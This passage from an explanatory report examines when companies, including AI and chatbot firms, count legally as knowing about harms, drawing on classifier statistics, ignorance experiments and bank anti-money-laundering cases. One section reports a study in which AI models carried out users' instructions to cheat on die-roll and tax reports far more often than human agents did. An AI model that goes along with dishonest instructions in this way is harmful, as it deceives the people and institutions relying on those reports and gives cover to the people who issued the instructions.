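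The main legal argument for saying no is that existing doctrines all start with a person. Willful blindness requires a belief, and a score is not one. Companies normally acquire knowledge through their agents, but *Operational Agency* points out that an AI system cannot legally be an agent, because it cannot consent to the relationship or owe duties to anyone.

A score may also be very weak evidence. The service described earlier had 100 million harmless conversations a day, and its classifier wrongly flagged 100,000 of them. If there are also 1,000 dangerous conversations and the classifier catches 90% of them, only 900 of its 100,900 flags, or less than 1%, will be right. Even an employee who read one of those flags would not have reason to believe there was a high probability of danger.

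The answer changes if the company looks only at the highest scores. Suppose a stricter threshold catches half of the dangerous conversations but wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a million. There would be 600 flags a day, of which 500, or 83%, would be right. If managers knew this and told staff not to open those 600 conversations, they would be in much the same position as Pentalpha, because they would believe that each flag was probably right and would have taken a deliberate step to avoid confirming it.

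Courts have been cautious about machine alerts in policing, a related setting. Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that 9.1% of police responses to alerts from ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, produced documented evidence of a gun-related offense, though the vendor disputes the finding. *Operational Agency* notes that a federal appeals court had already questioned whether a single alert gives police reasonable suspicion, a much lower standard than knowledge. In a 2025 settlement, Chicago agreed that an alert alone does not justify stopping or patting down anyone. These cases concern limits on the police, so they do not settle what a company knows. Still, it would be odd to treat an unread score as knowledge when officers who read an alert may not even have grounds for suspicion.

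It seems best to treat an ordinary unread score as evidence of what the company should have known. The case is stronger if the company had good reason to trust the score, particularly if someone decided to leave it unread.

### A formula for what a company knows

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* proposes to measure a company's knowledge by how quickly and reliably it could establish a fact. Each procedure it could use, such as searching its records and checking the results, gets a score of

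s = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

where ε is the procedure's total error rate, T is the time it takes, and τ is a reference time that depends on the context. The score of the best available procedure is the company's score for that fact. If it reaches a threshold, the law would treat the company as knowing the fact.

The legal categories then depend on what the company did with the procedure. It has actual knowledge if it ran a sufficiently reliable one, and constructive knowledge if it could reasonably have run one but didn't. Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding a procedure that would have reliably revealed the truth with little effort. Disabling a search index or filtering out alerts from a good compliance model could be evidence of willful blindness.

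In one of the paper's examples, a regulator has warned a financial firm that certain transaction patterns suggest sanctions evasion. A compliance officer could search for the patterns in seconds, with almost no errors, but a senior manager tells the team to run no new screens until the next scheduled audit. This looks like willful blindness under *Global-Tech* too, provided the warning made the manager believe that evasion was probable. Without the warning, the search would be just as fast and accurate, so the score would be the same, but the manager would have no particular suspicion. The formula measures how easy it was to find out, while the Supreme Court's test also depends on what someone believed. That makes the formula more useful for constructive knowledge, where it could help cover firms that never become suspicious.

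The measure's results can be strange, though. The paper tests it on two imaginary companies, one with an old keyword search and one with a modern AI search, using 62 documents and a threshold of 0.7. The keyword search missed documents that used euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing, which fairly illustrates how a poor search can keep a company ignorant. On another question, both companies found the right answer, but the keyword search took 5.9 seconds and scored 0.63, while the AI search took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. The slower search put the first company below the threshold, so the measure treats it as not knowing an answer it had found.

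Noisy scores are a more serious problem. The classifier that produced 100,900 flags is wrong about only 0.1% of all conversations. If it ran quickly, its score would be close to 1, and the company would count as knowing that every flagged user was dangerous, even though more than 99% of them were not. The paper calls for companies to check that a model claiming 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. That check would expose the problem, but the formula doesn't include it. A workable formula would have to use the probability that a particular flag is right.

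### Charging a company with its own logs

*Operational Agency* proposes that when an AI system causes harm, courts use the system's design goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of the developer's intent, foresight and care, without needing a formula. The proposal includes the rule about logs mentioned earlier, under which a danger recorded in the logs or internal risk scores counts as constructive knowledge. The developer's duty to monitor the system's predictions and act would increase with the power of those predictions.

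The article applies this to a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Its sensors had detected and tracked her, but its software classified the crash as a side collision and did not recognize that she was under the car.

The Cruise crash is an awkward example for a rule about logs. The system recorded the collision but did not identify the danger that mattered, and no employee could have read the record in time. The article also cites Cruise's investigation and safety recall as proof of constructive knowledge, but both came after the crash, so they do not show what Cruise should have known before it. The better argument is about design, because other companies had published plans for their vehicles to stop after a collision,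 and Cruise could have done the same without predicting this exact accident. The rule about logs fits better where warnings build up over weeks, as with the 38 flags alleged in the Gavalas lawsuit against Google.

One objection is that a large chatbot company would be responsible for 100,900 flags a day, most of them false. If each flag took five minutes to review, the company would need about 1,050 people working eight-hour shifts. It could avoid that expense by switching the classifier off.

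*Operational Agency* has a partial answer, because it keeps the usual test for negligence. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

If reviewers cost $36 an hour, each flag costs $3 to check and the whole job costs about $303,000 a day, or about $340 for each dangerous conversation found. That is cheap if even a small share of those conversations would otherwise end in someone's death and reviewers could often prevent it. The figure leaves out the loss of privacy for the 100,000 harmless users, which could be a serious harm. Still, the false flags are a much better reason for denying that the company knew about a particular user than for excusing it from looking at all.

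### Does testing create liability?

Companies also learn about dangers by attacking their own systems before release, which is called red-teaming. For example, testers might try to trick a chatbot into helping build a bomb, then write a report on what worked. That report would be valuable to a plaintiff suing the company.

Courts have often used such documents as evidence. *Operational Agency* cites a case in which an appeals court allowed a manufacturer's internal study of breast implants to be used to show that the company had notice of the risks. In 1981, a California court relied on Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew about the dangers of the Pinto's fuel system. A red-team report could serve the same purpose. It could also turn a case of negligence into one of recklessness, since a company that releases a chatbot after reading about its faults has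 consciously accepted the risk.

However, skipping the tests may not help. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US product law, a seller is treated as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. The untested company therefore has the same constructive knowledge as a tested one, but has had no chance to fix the problems. *Operational Agency* goes further, arguing that failing to red-team is itself strong evidence of carelessness, because leading AI companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would do it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI testing is no longer in force, but the article maintains that red-teaming is still the industry standard.

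This protection against deliberate ignorance depends on courts treating a chatbot as a product, and courts have often refused to treat software as one. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a product-liability claim to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. The judge distinguished the chatbot's words from its design, such as its lack of age checks. The ruling came at an early stage and did not decide whether a company's own test results prove what it knew. But if other courts accept the distinction, chatbot companies will find it harder to defend themselves by saying they never tested for a fault.

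Testing is most legally risky for a company that finds a fault and doesn't fix it. *Operational Agency* suggests that one internal email about a possible risk should count moderately against a developer, while a series of warnings that managers overrode for commercial reasons should count heavily. Even under product law, a company that expects to find more faults than it can fix would have some reason to keep its tests narrow, because a jury may be angrier if managers ignored a warning than if the company never ran the test.

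## Laboratory experiments on avoiding inconvenient information

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's managers avoided a fact on purpose or never thought to look for it. In a laboratory, researchers can offer people a fact for free, count how many turn it down, and compare their choices with those of people who had the fact from the start.

### The button that many people leave alone

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the standard experiment in 2007. A decider picks option A or option B, and the choice sets the pay of both the decider and an anonymous recipient, who has no say. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, give the payoffs:

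| Option | If their interests conflict | If their interests match |
|---|---|---|
| A | Decider $6, recipient $1 | Decider $6, recipient $5 |
| B | Decider $5, recipient $5 | Decider $5, recipient $1 |

In the full-information version, deciders knew that taking an extra dollar would cost the recipient $4, and 74% chose the fair option, B.

In the hidden-information version, a coin flip determines which column applies. Deciders see their own pay but not the recipient's, which they can reveal for free by clicking a button before they choose A or B. When interests conflicted, only 37% chose B. Every decider who had left the numbers hidden took the $6, while 75% of those who had looked chose B. Across both columns, 44% of deciders never looked, according to a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*.

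A purely selfish decider gains nothing from ignorance here, because A pays $6 either way. Ignorance is useful to people who would feel obliged to choose B if they knew the truth, and many deciders seem to have been in that position. If 75% of those who looked chose B and nobody else did, a total of 37% means that about half the deciders looked. The drop from 74% to 37% must then have come from the half who didn't look. Assuming that the two versions drew similar people, roughly three-quarters of that half would have chosen B with full information.

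Larson and Capra repeated the experiment with paper folders because clicking a button to reveal the recipient's pay takes a little effort and delays the payment. Deciders had to open either a folder that revealed the recipient's pay or one that did not, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen which. Even so, 53% chose not to look, and fair choices in the conflict version fell from 78% to 22%. With only 27 deciders, these percentages are rough.

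Larger datasets show a similar pattern. Grossman and Hua combine 14 studies of the game and find that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, though the share in a single study ranged from 16% to 73%. In *Ignorance by choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues analyzed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, covering 56 treatment effects. They found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information, which reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. By the same calculation as before, about four in ten of the people who avoided the information would have been more generous with it, well below the three-quarters implied by the 2007 experiment.

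### Excuses and inattention

Some people who don't press the button would take the $6 whatever they learned, and others are barely reading the screen, so not everyone who stays ignorant is looking for an excuse. Grossman and Hua think that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable part of the ignorance, but they don't estimate how much.

People readily press the button when ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice, which is the best evidence for excuse-seeking. The best evidence against it is that the layout of the screen strongly affects how often people stay ignorant. In the 2007 experiment, deciders stayed ignorant by doing nothing. Grossman found in 2014 that ignorance fell sharply when deciders had to choose actively between looking and not looking, and fell further when they saw the numbers unless they opted out. In another experiment, putting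 the decision to look on a separate screen also reduced ignorance substantially. Grossman and Hua also list studies that found no effect, including some in Norway and some that involved trust between the players.

If defaults matter as much for companies, it could make a real difference whether the software a deployer buys has logging and risk scores on by default. However, these experiments did not study software purchases, and a company's lawyers may well review the settings.

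*The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance* (2019) reports that small payments also reduced ignorance, by more than 30 percentage points, while messages about social norms made no significant difference. Vu, the lead researcher on the meta-analysis, suspects that strong moral language can backfire because it threatens people's self-image. A small payment would probably not sway a company with a large financial reason to stay ignorant. The chatbot company in the economic example saved $0.5 million by not testing, so it would want at least that much to run the tests.

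### Loan officers who skip the explanation

Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, ran an experiment closer to a business decision. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided whether a private US lender would approve real $10,000 loans. The 2,512 participants were recruited online, according to Rand (2026), *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. For each pair of borrowers, an AI system estimated one borrower's chance of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow the AI's recommendation on which loan to fund, or override it and approve both. They could also ask for an explanation of the risk estimates, which might reveal that race or gender had counted against a borrower.

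Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the risk scores but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

Chan also tested whether participants simply disliked explanations. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a version of the experiment that replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones. In that version, the gap between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. This is better evidence of excuse-seeking than the original button game, because a bored participant would skip both kinds of explanation.

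Participants were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to move toward treating the two borrowers equally when the explanations showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment with 48 people. Those who saw a visual explanation of the AI's bias made fairer decisions than those who had the AI's advice without an explanation or had no AI at all. But these explanations did not significantly reduce people's tendency to defer to the AI, and they made the system harder to use. A company could therefore have an honest reason to leave them out.

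The bonus accounts for only a small part of the avoidance in Chan's experiment. About 80% of participants looked at the risk scores, but only about 45% looked at an explanation when they had the option, so many skipped it even without money at stake. Some may not have recognized its value. In a second experiment, which removed the question of fairness, the AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could discount the rating if they learned it was based on the gap. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. After researchers explained this reasoning to them, the amount rose by 23.7%. Training could correct this kind of mistake, but it would do little to change the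 behavior of a loan officer who avoids the explanation because they expect it to be awkward.

### Telling an AI system to maximize profit

People can also avoid inconvenient details by giving vague orders. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to roll a die ten times in private and report the results, for one cent per point. Some reported their own rolls, and others instructed a machine that reported for them.

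| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine exactly what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose an honest or dishonest dataset to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved in much the same way.

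Participants probably had a fair idea of what they were asking for, since in a separate check the most common prediction of what the machine would do after training on each dataset was correct. They avoided having to spell it out, which is not quite strategic ignorance. A manager can do the same by telling a sales chatbot to maximize revenue without writing that it should mislead customers. Köbis and colleagues recommend against interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

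When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25% asked for some cheating, about as many as when they set exact rules. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. Across the die-roll task and a tax-reporting task, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while AI models followed about 60% to 95%. Those models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on the specific form of cheating to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' obedience the most.

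An employee who refuses an order usually tells the boss why, so the boss can no longer claim not to have realized what the order meant. If an AI model carries out the order without objecting, the boss gets no such warning.

### How people judge someone who chose not to know

If people punish those who knowingly cause harm more than those who chose not to find out, ignorance can be an advantage even where no law rewards it. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2013) tested this in *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* by adding to the game a third person who saw the decider's choice and the resulting pay and could punish the decider. When the outcome was unfair, deciders who had not looked received less punishment than those who had looked and brought about the same outcome. They received more punishment than those who had looked when the outcome was not unfair.

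The first result resembles liability that depends on knowledge. The second has no good counterpart in a lawsuit, because nobody sues a company that never tested its chatbot if the chatbot happened to harm no one. Courts mostly hear cases in which someone was hurt, and those are the cases in which not looking helped the decision-maker. An inspector who visits before anything goes wrong could penalize that company too.

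*A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews other experiments and finds that people blame someone who chose to stay ignorant less than someone who knew, but significantly more than someone who was ignorant by accident. These judgments are more lenient than the rule in *Global-Tech*, which treats willful blindness as knowledge, and a jury might be more lenient too. People also blame someone less if the information would have been expensive to get, which favors a small deployer over a developer with cheap probes.

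People blame those who choose not to know partly because they doubt the information would have changed anything. In a study that Kirfel and colleagues describe, participants read about a chief executive who launched a harmful product without knowing about the harm. If the executive had chosen not to know, participants thought it more likely that the launch would have gone ahead anyway. That judgment may be too harsh, at least as a general rule, because most of the people who didn't look in the 2007 experiment would probably have been fair if they had known.

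Chan (2025) also tested punishment. The preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, described three kinds of loan officer who had made a selfish decision. The first knew the AI took race into account, the second did not know, and the third had declined a chance to find out. Participants could cut another person's $10 bonus, paying one cent per dollar cut. Altiorem reports that penalties were 51% higher for people who chose not to learn, but does not specify the comparison group. The result contradicts Bartling and colleagues if that group was people who knew, but fits the usual ranking if it was people who had no chance to find out.

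### What changes inside a company

The amounts at stake in these experiments were small, often a dollar or less. A company might save millions by not looking or by finding a fault early, so larger stakes could push it either way.

The motives differ too. Participants mostly seem to have been protecting their opinion of themselves, which a company doesn't have, while the company in the economic models is trying to reduce what it pays. But companies act through employees, who have consciences and often earn bonuses. A bank that fears a discrimination suit might want its loan officers to read every explanation, but its own pay scheme might lead them to avoid the explanations by rewarding them for loans that get repaid.

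Participants also decided alone and usually only once. Keeping a whole company ignorant is harder, because one curious engineer can run the test and email the result to everyone. A company also keeps running the same system, so finding a fault can prevent years of harm. However, a company's lawyers can supply respectable reasons for not looking, while participants had to think of their own.

Records are probably the biggest difference between these experiments and a company. Larson and Capra made sure that nobody could trace a decider's choice, so participants did not have to worry about being found out. A company does, because a manager who cancels a test may leave messages about it. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

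Experiments with working managers are more directly relevant, although they may not measure a choice to stay ignorant. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports on a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described an AI system as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors, and individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points. The managers may have checked less carefully because they felt that someone else was responsible, not because they wanted to avoid finding errors.

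## Bank enforcement cases: what happened when monitoring was switched off or narrowed

US law requires banks to monitor their customers' transactions. When a bank fails to do so, prosecutors and regulators sometimes publish its emails, staffing figures and monitoring software settings. These records provide evidence of how real companies behave.

### A legal duty to look

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must run an anti-money-laundering program that includes internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent testing and checks on customers. It must also file a confidential suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department, when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of $5,000 or more is suspicious.

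The phrase "has reason to suspect" covers constructive knowledge. The duty to run a program goes further, because a bank with a poor program breaks the law even if nobody can prove what a good one would have found. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank puts the maximum fine at $69,733 for each day of a willful violation. In these civil cases, "willful" covers reckless disregard as well as willful blindness, so FinCEN can penalize the kind of recklessness that the Supreme Court found insufficient in *Global-Tech*. The duty to run a program is close to the duty to monitor that Arlen and Kraakman recommend.

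Large banks do most of their monitoring with software. It checks transactions against rules called scenarios, which describe patterns such as a large cash deposit that quickly leaves the account. A transaction that meets a scenario's thresholds produces an alert, the bank's version of a flag. An analyst then decides whether to investigate further or report it.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States and a subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to a conspiracy that included failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering program and laundering money. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, describes what the bank's monitoring software left out.

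After about 2011, TD's monitoring software skipped all domestic transfers through the automated clearinghouse (ACH), the network that carries direct deposits and bill payments. It also skipped most checks, transfers between accounts at TD and many other kinds of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank failed to monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, or 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value. These transactions were a mix of lower and higher risk, so the $18.3 trillion is not an estimate of how much crime the bank missed.

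Some of TD's monitoring could hardly have caught anything. The bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017. Three years later it added Zelle payments to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged activity only if more than $10,000 came in or more than $9,000 went out within five days. But TD capped a customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days. The bank then told its regulator that it had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

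Budget limits explain much of this. Senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to grow from year to year. TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering program in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the chief anti-money-laundering officer wrote to a senior executive about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget stayed roughly flat. Both that officer and the head of the US program praised themselves in annual self-assessments for staying within the flat budget.

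Employees and outsiders had repeatedly raised concerns. In 2012 staff raised the risk rating of domestic ACH transfers, largely because nobody was monitoring them, and proposed new monitoring scenarios, but an executive rejected the proposal. In 2019 and again in 2020, another employee argued unsuccessfully for monitoring ACH transfers and checks. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), criticized its monitoring in 2013 and its technology in 2018. Internal auditors and three outside consultants also found problems.

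The consequences are clearest in the case of Da Ying Sze, who laundered more than $470 million through TD, sometimes depositing over $1 million in cash in a day. He gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. One branch manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Branch staff sent some referrals to the anti-money-laundering team, which was understaffed and had a backlog. In August 2020 a manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop sending referrals on customers it already knew about, unless their unusual activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several branch employees took this to mean the bank was comfortable with what Sze was doing.

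TD also had a monitoring scenario for large cash deposits by businesses, but switched it off in 2011, supposedly to adjust it, and left it off until late 2022. If it had stayed on, it would have produced 271 alerts on business accounts that Sze's network controlled, and about 161 on the main account of a supposed jewelry business that deposited $122 million in cash.

TD Bank's penalties totaled $3.1 billion (Fortune, 2024). According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the Justice Department's share was a $1.43 billion fine and a $452 million forfeiture, after a 20% reduction for partial cooperation and repairs to the bank's compliance program. The OCC (2024) also restricted the bank's growth.

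It is unclear whether the penalties were large enough to make monitoring worthwhile for TD. The violations ran for nearly ten years, so the penalties come to a little over $300 million a year. If TD had expected a one-in-three chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would have been about $100 million a year, and cutting back on monitoring would have paid if it saved more than that. FinCEN found that TD spent an order of magnitude less than its peers, but its order does not give the savings in dollars. This calculation also leaves out the limit on growth, which could cost a large bank more than the fines.

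### Saving money or avoiding knowledge?

The four tests for telling strategic ignorance from innocent reasons give mixed results for TD. Some of the evidence comes only from FinCEN's order, and the bank neither admits nor denies the parts of the order that go beyond its guilty plea.

TD's gaps in monitoring look more like an attempt to save money than to avoid legal duties, because the duty to report applied to wires, which it partly monitored, as well as to checks, which it mostly didn't. The changes TD made to its scenarios look worse, because nearly all of them reduced the number of alerts. Managers allowed staff to take countries off the list that triggered alerts but not to add any. Adding a country costs little, but reviewing the resulting alerts is expensive. One internal review found that adding every high-risk country to the scenarios for cash machines would increase their monthly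 alerts by more than 250%. A bank that avoids information it could get cheaply because it would have to act on it is strategically ignorant, even if its managers want to save on wages rather than avoid lawsuits.

TD did analyze some of the same data to track revenue. It had opened hundreds of accounts for a Pennsylvania company that claimed to be a travel agency and that moved over $85 million in cash. FinCEN found that TD's business side tracked changes in the company's account activity for monthly revenue reports, but the bank never used the cash activity to reassess the company's risk.

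There were also written instructions not to look, though they came from managers worried about cost rather than from lawyers. In 2021, managers called new monitoring scenarios "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required. Two years earlier, a committee had learned that the bank had never given 1.6 million customers a risk score. The committee knew that a small sample suggested more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk, but it recommended against any special effort to deal with them, partly because that would take resources from other projects. It also discussed how staff should "align on messaging to regulators".

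TD nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, when it was already under investigation. So it could afford the staff. The law had stayed much the same, but the chance of punishment had risen. Cost was probably TD's main motive for limiting its monitoring, but several of its decisions to save money were also decisions not to find out what it would have to report.

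U.S. Bank, which settled in February 2018, is a clearer case of strategic ignorance. FinCEN (2018) found that the bank had capped the number of alerts its software could send for investigation. The Department of Justice charged that the bank based these caps on staffing levels and that its chief compliance officer hid the practice from the OCC. To check whether its thresholds were too high, the bank investigated samples of transactions that fell just below them. It regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of these transactions, and as much as 80%. Employees repeatedly asked for lower thresholds and more staff, but according to the Department of Justice, the bank stopped running the tests instead.

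Ending the tests saved little compared with the cost of reviewing everything they indicated needed review. The main effect was that the bank stopped getting regular proof that its thresholds were wrong. A chatbot company could run the same kind of test by reading a sample of conversations that scored just below its threshold, and it would be just as tempted to stop if the results were bad.

TD's managers knew that another bank had settled a similar case. The head of TD's US program told an oversight committee that TD, unlike that bank, tested below its thresholds. In fact, TD had effectively stopped this testing by the beginning of 2018, and over the next five years it tested only one of about 40 scenarios.

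### HSBC and JPMorgan

HSBC's 2012 settlement covered failures at all three stages: logging, classifying and acting. The logging failure involved payments for customers in countries under US sanctions, such as Iran and Sudan. HSBC companies abroad removed the countries' names from payment messages before sending them to the United States, so that filters there would not block the payments. Some messages carried notes such as "do not mention Iran". The Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering* says that HSBC's US bank complained repeatedly from 2001 to 2006 that one type of payment message made it impossible to screen these payments properly. The HSBC companies abroad were keeping the US bank ignorant, and cost can't explain it, since editing the messages took extra work.

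HSBC's US bank sorted countries into four levels of risk and, as it admitted in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), knowingly set its monitoring software to ignore wire transfers by most customers in the two lowest. Until May 2009 it put Mexico in the lowest level, although the State Department had named the country a primary concern for money laundering as early as 2000. As a result, the software ignored $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the US bank.

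HSBC also had very few people to review the alerts its software did raise. In 2008 four employees reviewed 13,000 to 15,000 alerts a month, more than 150 each per working day. After the authorities stepped in, HSBC had about 430 people doing this work. Lowering the thresholds in 2008 would have achieved little without hiring more reviewers, and the shortage of reviewers gave the bank a reason to keep the thresholds high. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid another $665 million in civil penalties.

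JPMorgan failed to act on Bernard Madoff's fraud. For more than 20 years, Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, mainly through accounts at JPMorgan and its predecessors. In about 1996, another bank reported odd circular transactions between Madoff and a JPMorgan client and closed his account. Madoff moved that business to JPMorgan, where the transactions grew much larger. JPMorgan, which did not look into the transactions, thus gained the business that the other bank lost by doing so.

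JPMorgan's software issued two alerts about Madoff's accounts, in 2007 and 2008, but its staff had much stronger evidence. A trading desk in London had invested the bank's money in funds that fed into Madoff's business. In October 2008, the desk's researchers wrote that they could not verify his trades or where he kept his clients' assets. The London office reported to the British authorities that his returns were probably "too good to be true". Some legal and compliance staff in the United States knew of these suspicions but never told the American anti-money-laundering team, which decided whether to file a report there. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2014) states that JPMorgan filed no report in the United States until after Madoff's arrest in December 2008.

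JPMorgan did act on the information to protect itself. Between October and the arrest, it withdrew about $288 million of the roughly $370 million it had in the funds. In the Department of Justice's announcement of the criminal charges, US Attorney Preet Bharara said that JPMorgan "connected the dots when it mattered to its own profit". Madoff's main account fell from about $3 billion to $234 million in the six weeks before the arrest.

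The bank paid $2.05 billion in total. One of the two criminal charges was that it had no adequate system for passing information about clients from other parts of the business to its anti-money-laundering staff. Under this charge, prosecutors don't need to add up what different employees knew, as the court did in *Bank of New England*, because the lack of an adequate system is itself the offense.

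### Fines for missing messages

US rules require brokers to keep their business communications, so a broker can be penalized simply for lacking records, which did not happen to any of these banks. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Its employees had discussed business on personal phones, including over WhatsApp, and the firm had not kept the messages. In September 2022 the two agencies announced settlements totaling about $1.8 billion with a larger group of Wall Street firms.

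The agencies did not have to prove that the lost messages contained anything incriminating, which makes these fines the closest precedent for punishing an AI company that keeps no logs. By contrast, the judge in Google's antitrust case did not punish the company for its deleted chats. A duty to store every chatbot conversation would damage privacy much more than a duty to store brokers' messages, because those messages are mostly about work, while people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages.

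### When banks report too much

Heavy penalties for missed reports can create the opposite problem. The economist Előd Takáts modeled it in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model a bank knows more than the government about which transactions are suspicious, and the government uses the bank's reports to decide what to investigate. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering. In a simplified version, it will report a transaction whenever

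p × F > c

where p is the probability that the transaction is laundering, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. If filing costs $100 and the fine is $10,000, the bank reports anything with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $1 million, it reports anything above 0.01%. At some point the bank reports nearly everything, and the government learns no more than it would from no reports at all.

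A bank that reports everything also has little reason to work out which transactions are suspicious. A fine that is too high can therefore recreate the ignorance it was meant to prevent, while generating far more paperwork. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report to discourage useless ones.

US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, or more than 12,000 a day. That number does not show how many were useless. A low rate of investigation would not show this either, because the police can search old reports when a new suspect appears. Still, the number of reports a bank files is a poor way to judge it. TD eventually reported over 70% of the transactions by Sze's network, but the most useful fact was Sze's involvement, and TD named him as a subject in only six reports, which covered less than 10% of his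 illicit activity at the bank.

The same could easily happen with chatbots. If most of a company's flags were false, and it faced a large fine for each threat it failed to report but no penalty for false alarms, it might send every flag to the police, who would be no better than the company at finding the real threats. A penalty for failing to review flags would prevent some of this, since the company could avoid it without reporting everyone.

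Fear of penalties can also discourage a bank from trying better software, because the new software may reveal what the old software missed. In 2023, TD found that its planned new system would cover far more transactions and estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff. It did not tell its regulators about the gap. US regulators had tried to ease the fear of penalties in 2018 by saying that gaps exposed by a pilot program would not necessarily lead to action against a bank.

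### The cases nobody found

All of these cases became public because somebody got caught. Madoff's fraud collapsed, and investigators followed drug money to HSBC. TD discovered that five of its employees were helping launderers only after the police arrested one of them. These documents would not include a bank that avoided looking and whose criminal customers were never caught, or one whose managers agreed on the same policy but wrote nothing down. The known cases are therefore probably weighted toward large crimes and banks whose employees wrote careless emails.

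We therefore can't tell from these cases how common strategic ignorance is, even among banks. They do show that a legal duty to monitor is not enough by itself. TD had already paid $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report a different Ponzi scheme, and HSBC fell short of its own staffing plans within a year of its regulators lifting an earlier agreement to improve. Examiners visited both banks regularly. But these cases don't show that the duty does nothing, because the record also leaves out successes. Prosecutors would have had nothing to publish about a bank that started monitoring its checks after reading about TD.

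## Platform moderation: changing liability rules and what internal documents show

Banks in the United States have a legal duty to monitor their customers, but websites that carry other people's posts have never had a similar general duty. Congress and the courts have, however, repeatedly changed what a website risks by reading those posts and what it risks by ignoring them. Lawsuits and leaks have made public many internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that show how one large platform has behaved under these rules.

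### The moderator's dilemma

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), an online publisher sued CompuServe, an early online service, over allegedly libelous statements in a newsletter that CompuServe carried. A federal court dismissed the suit because CompuServe "neither knew nor had reason to know" of the statements. In *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a defense of online platforms from the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) points out that a service lost this protection once somebody complained. Until it received a complaint, a service was therefore safer not knowing what it carried.

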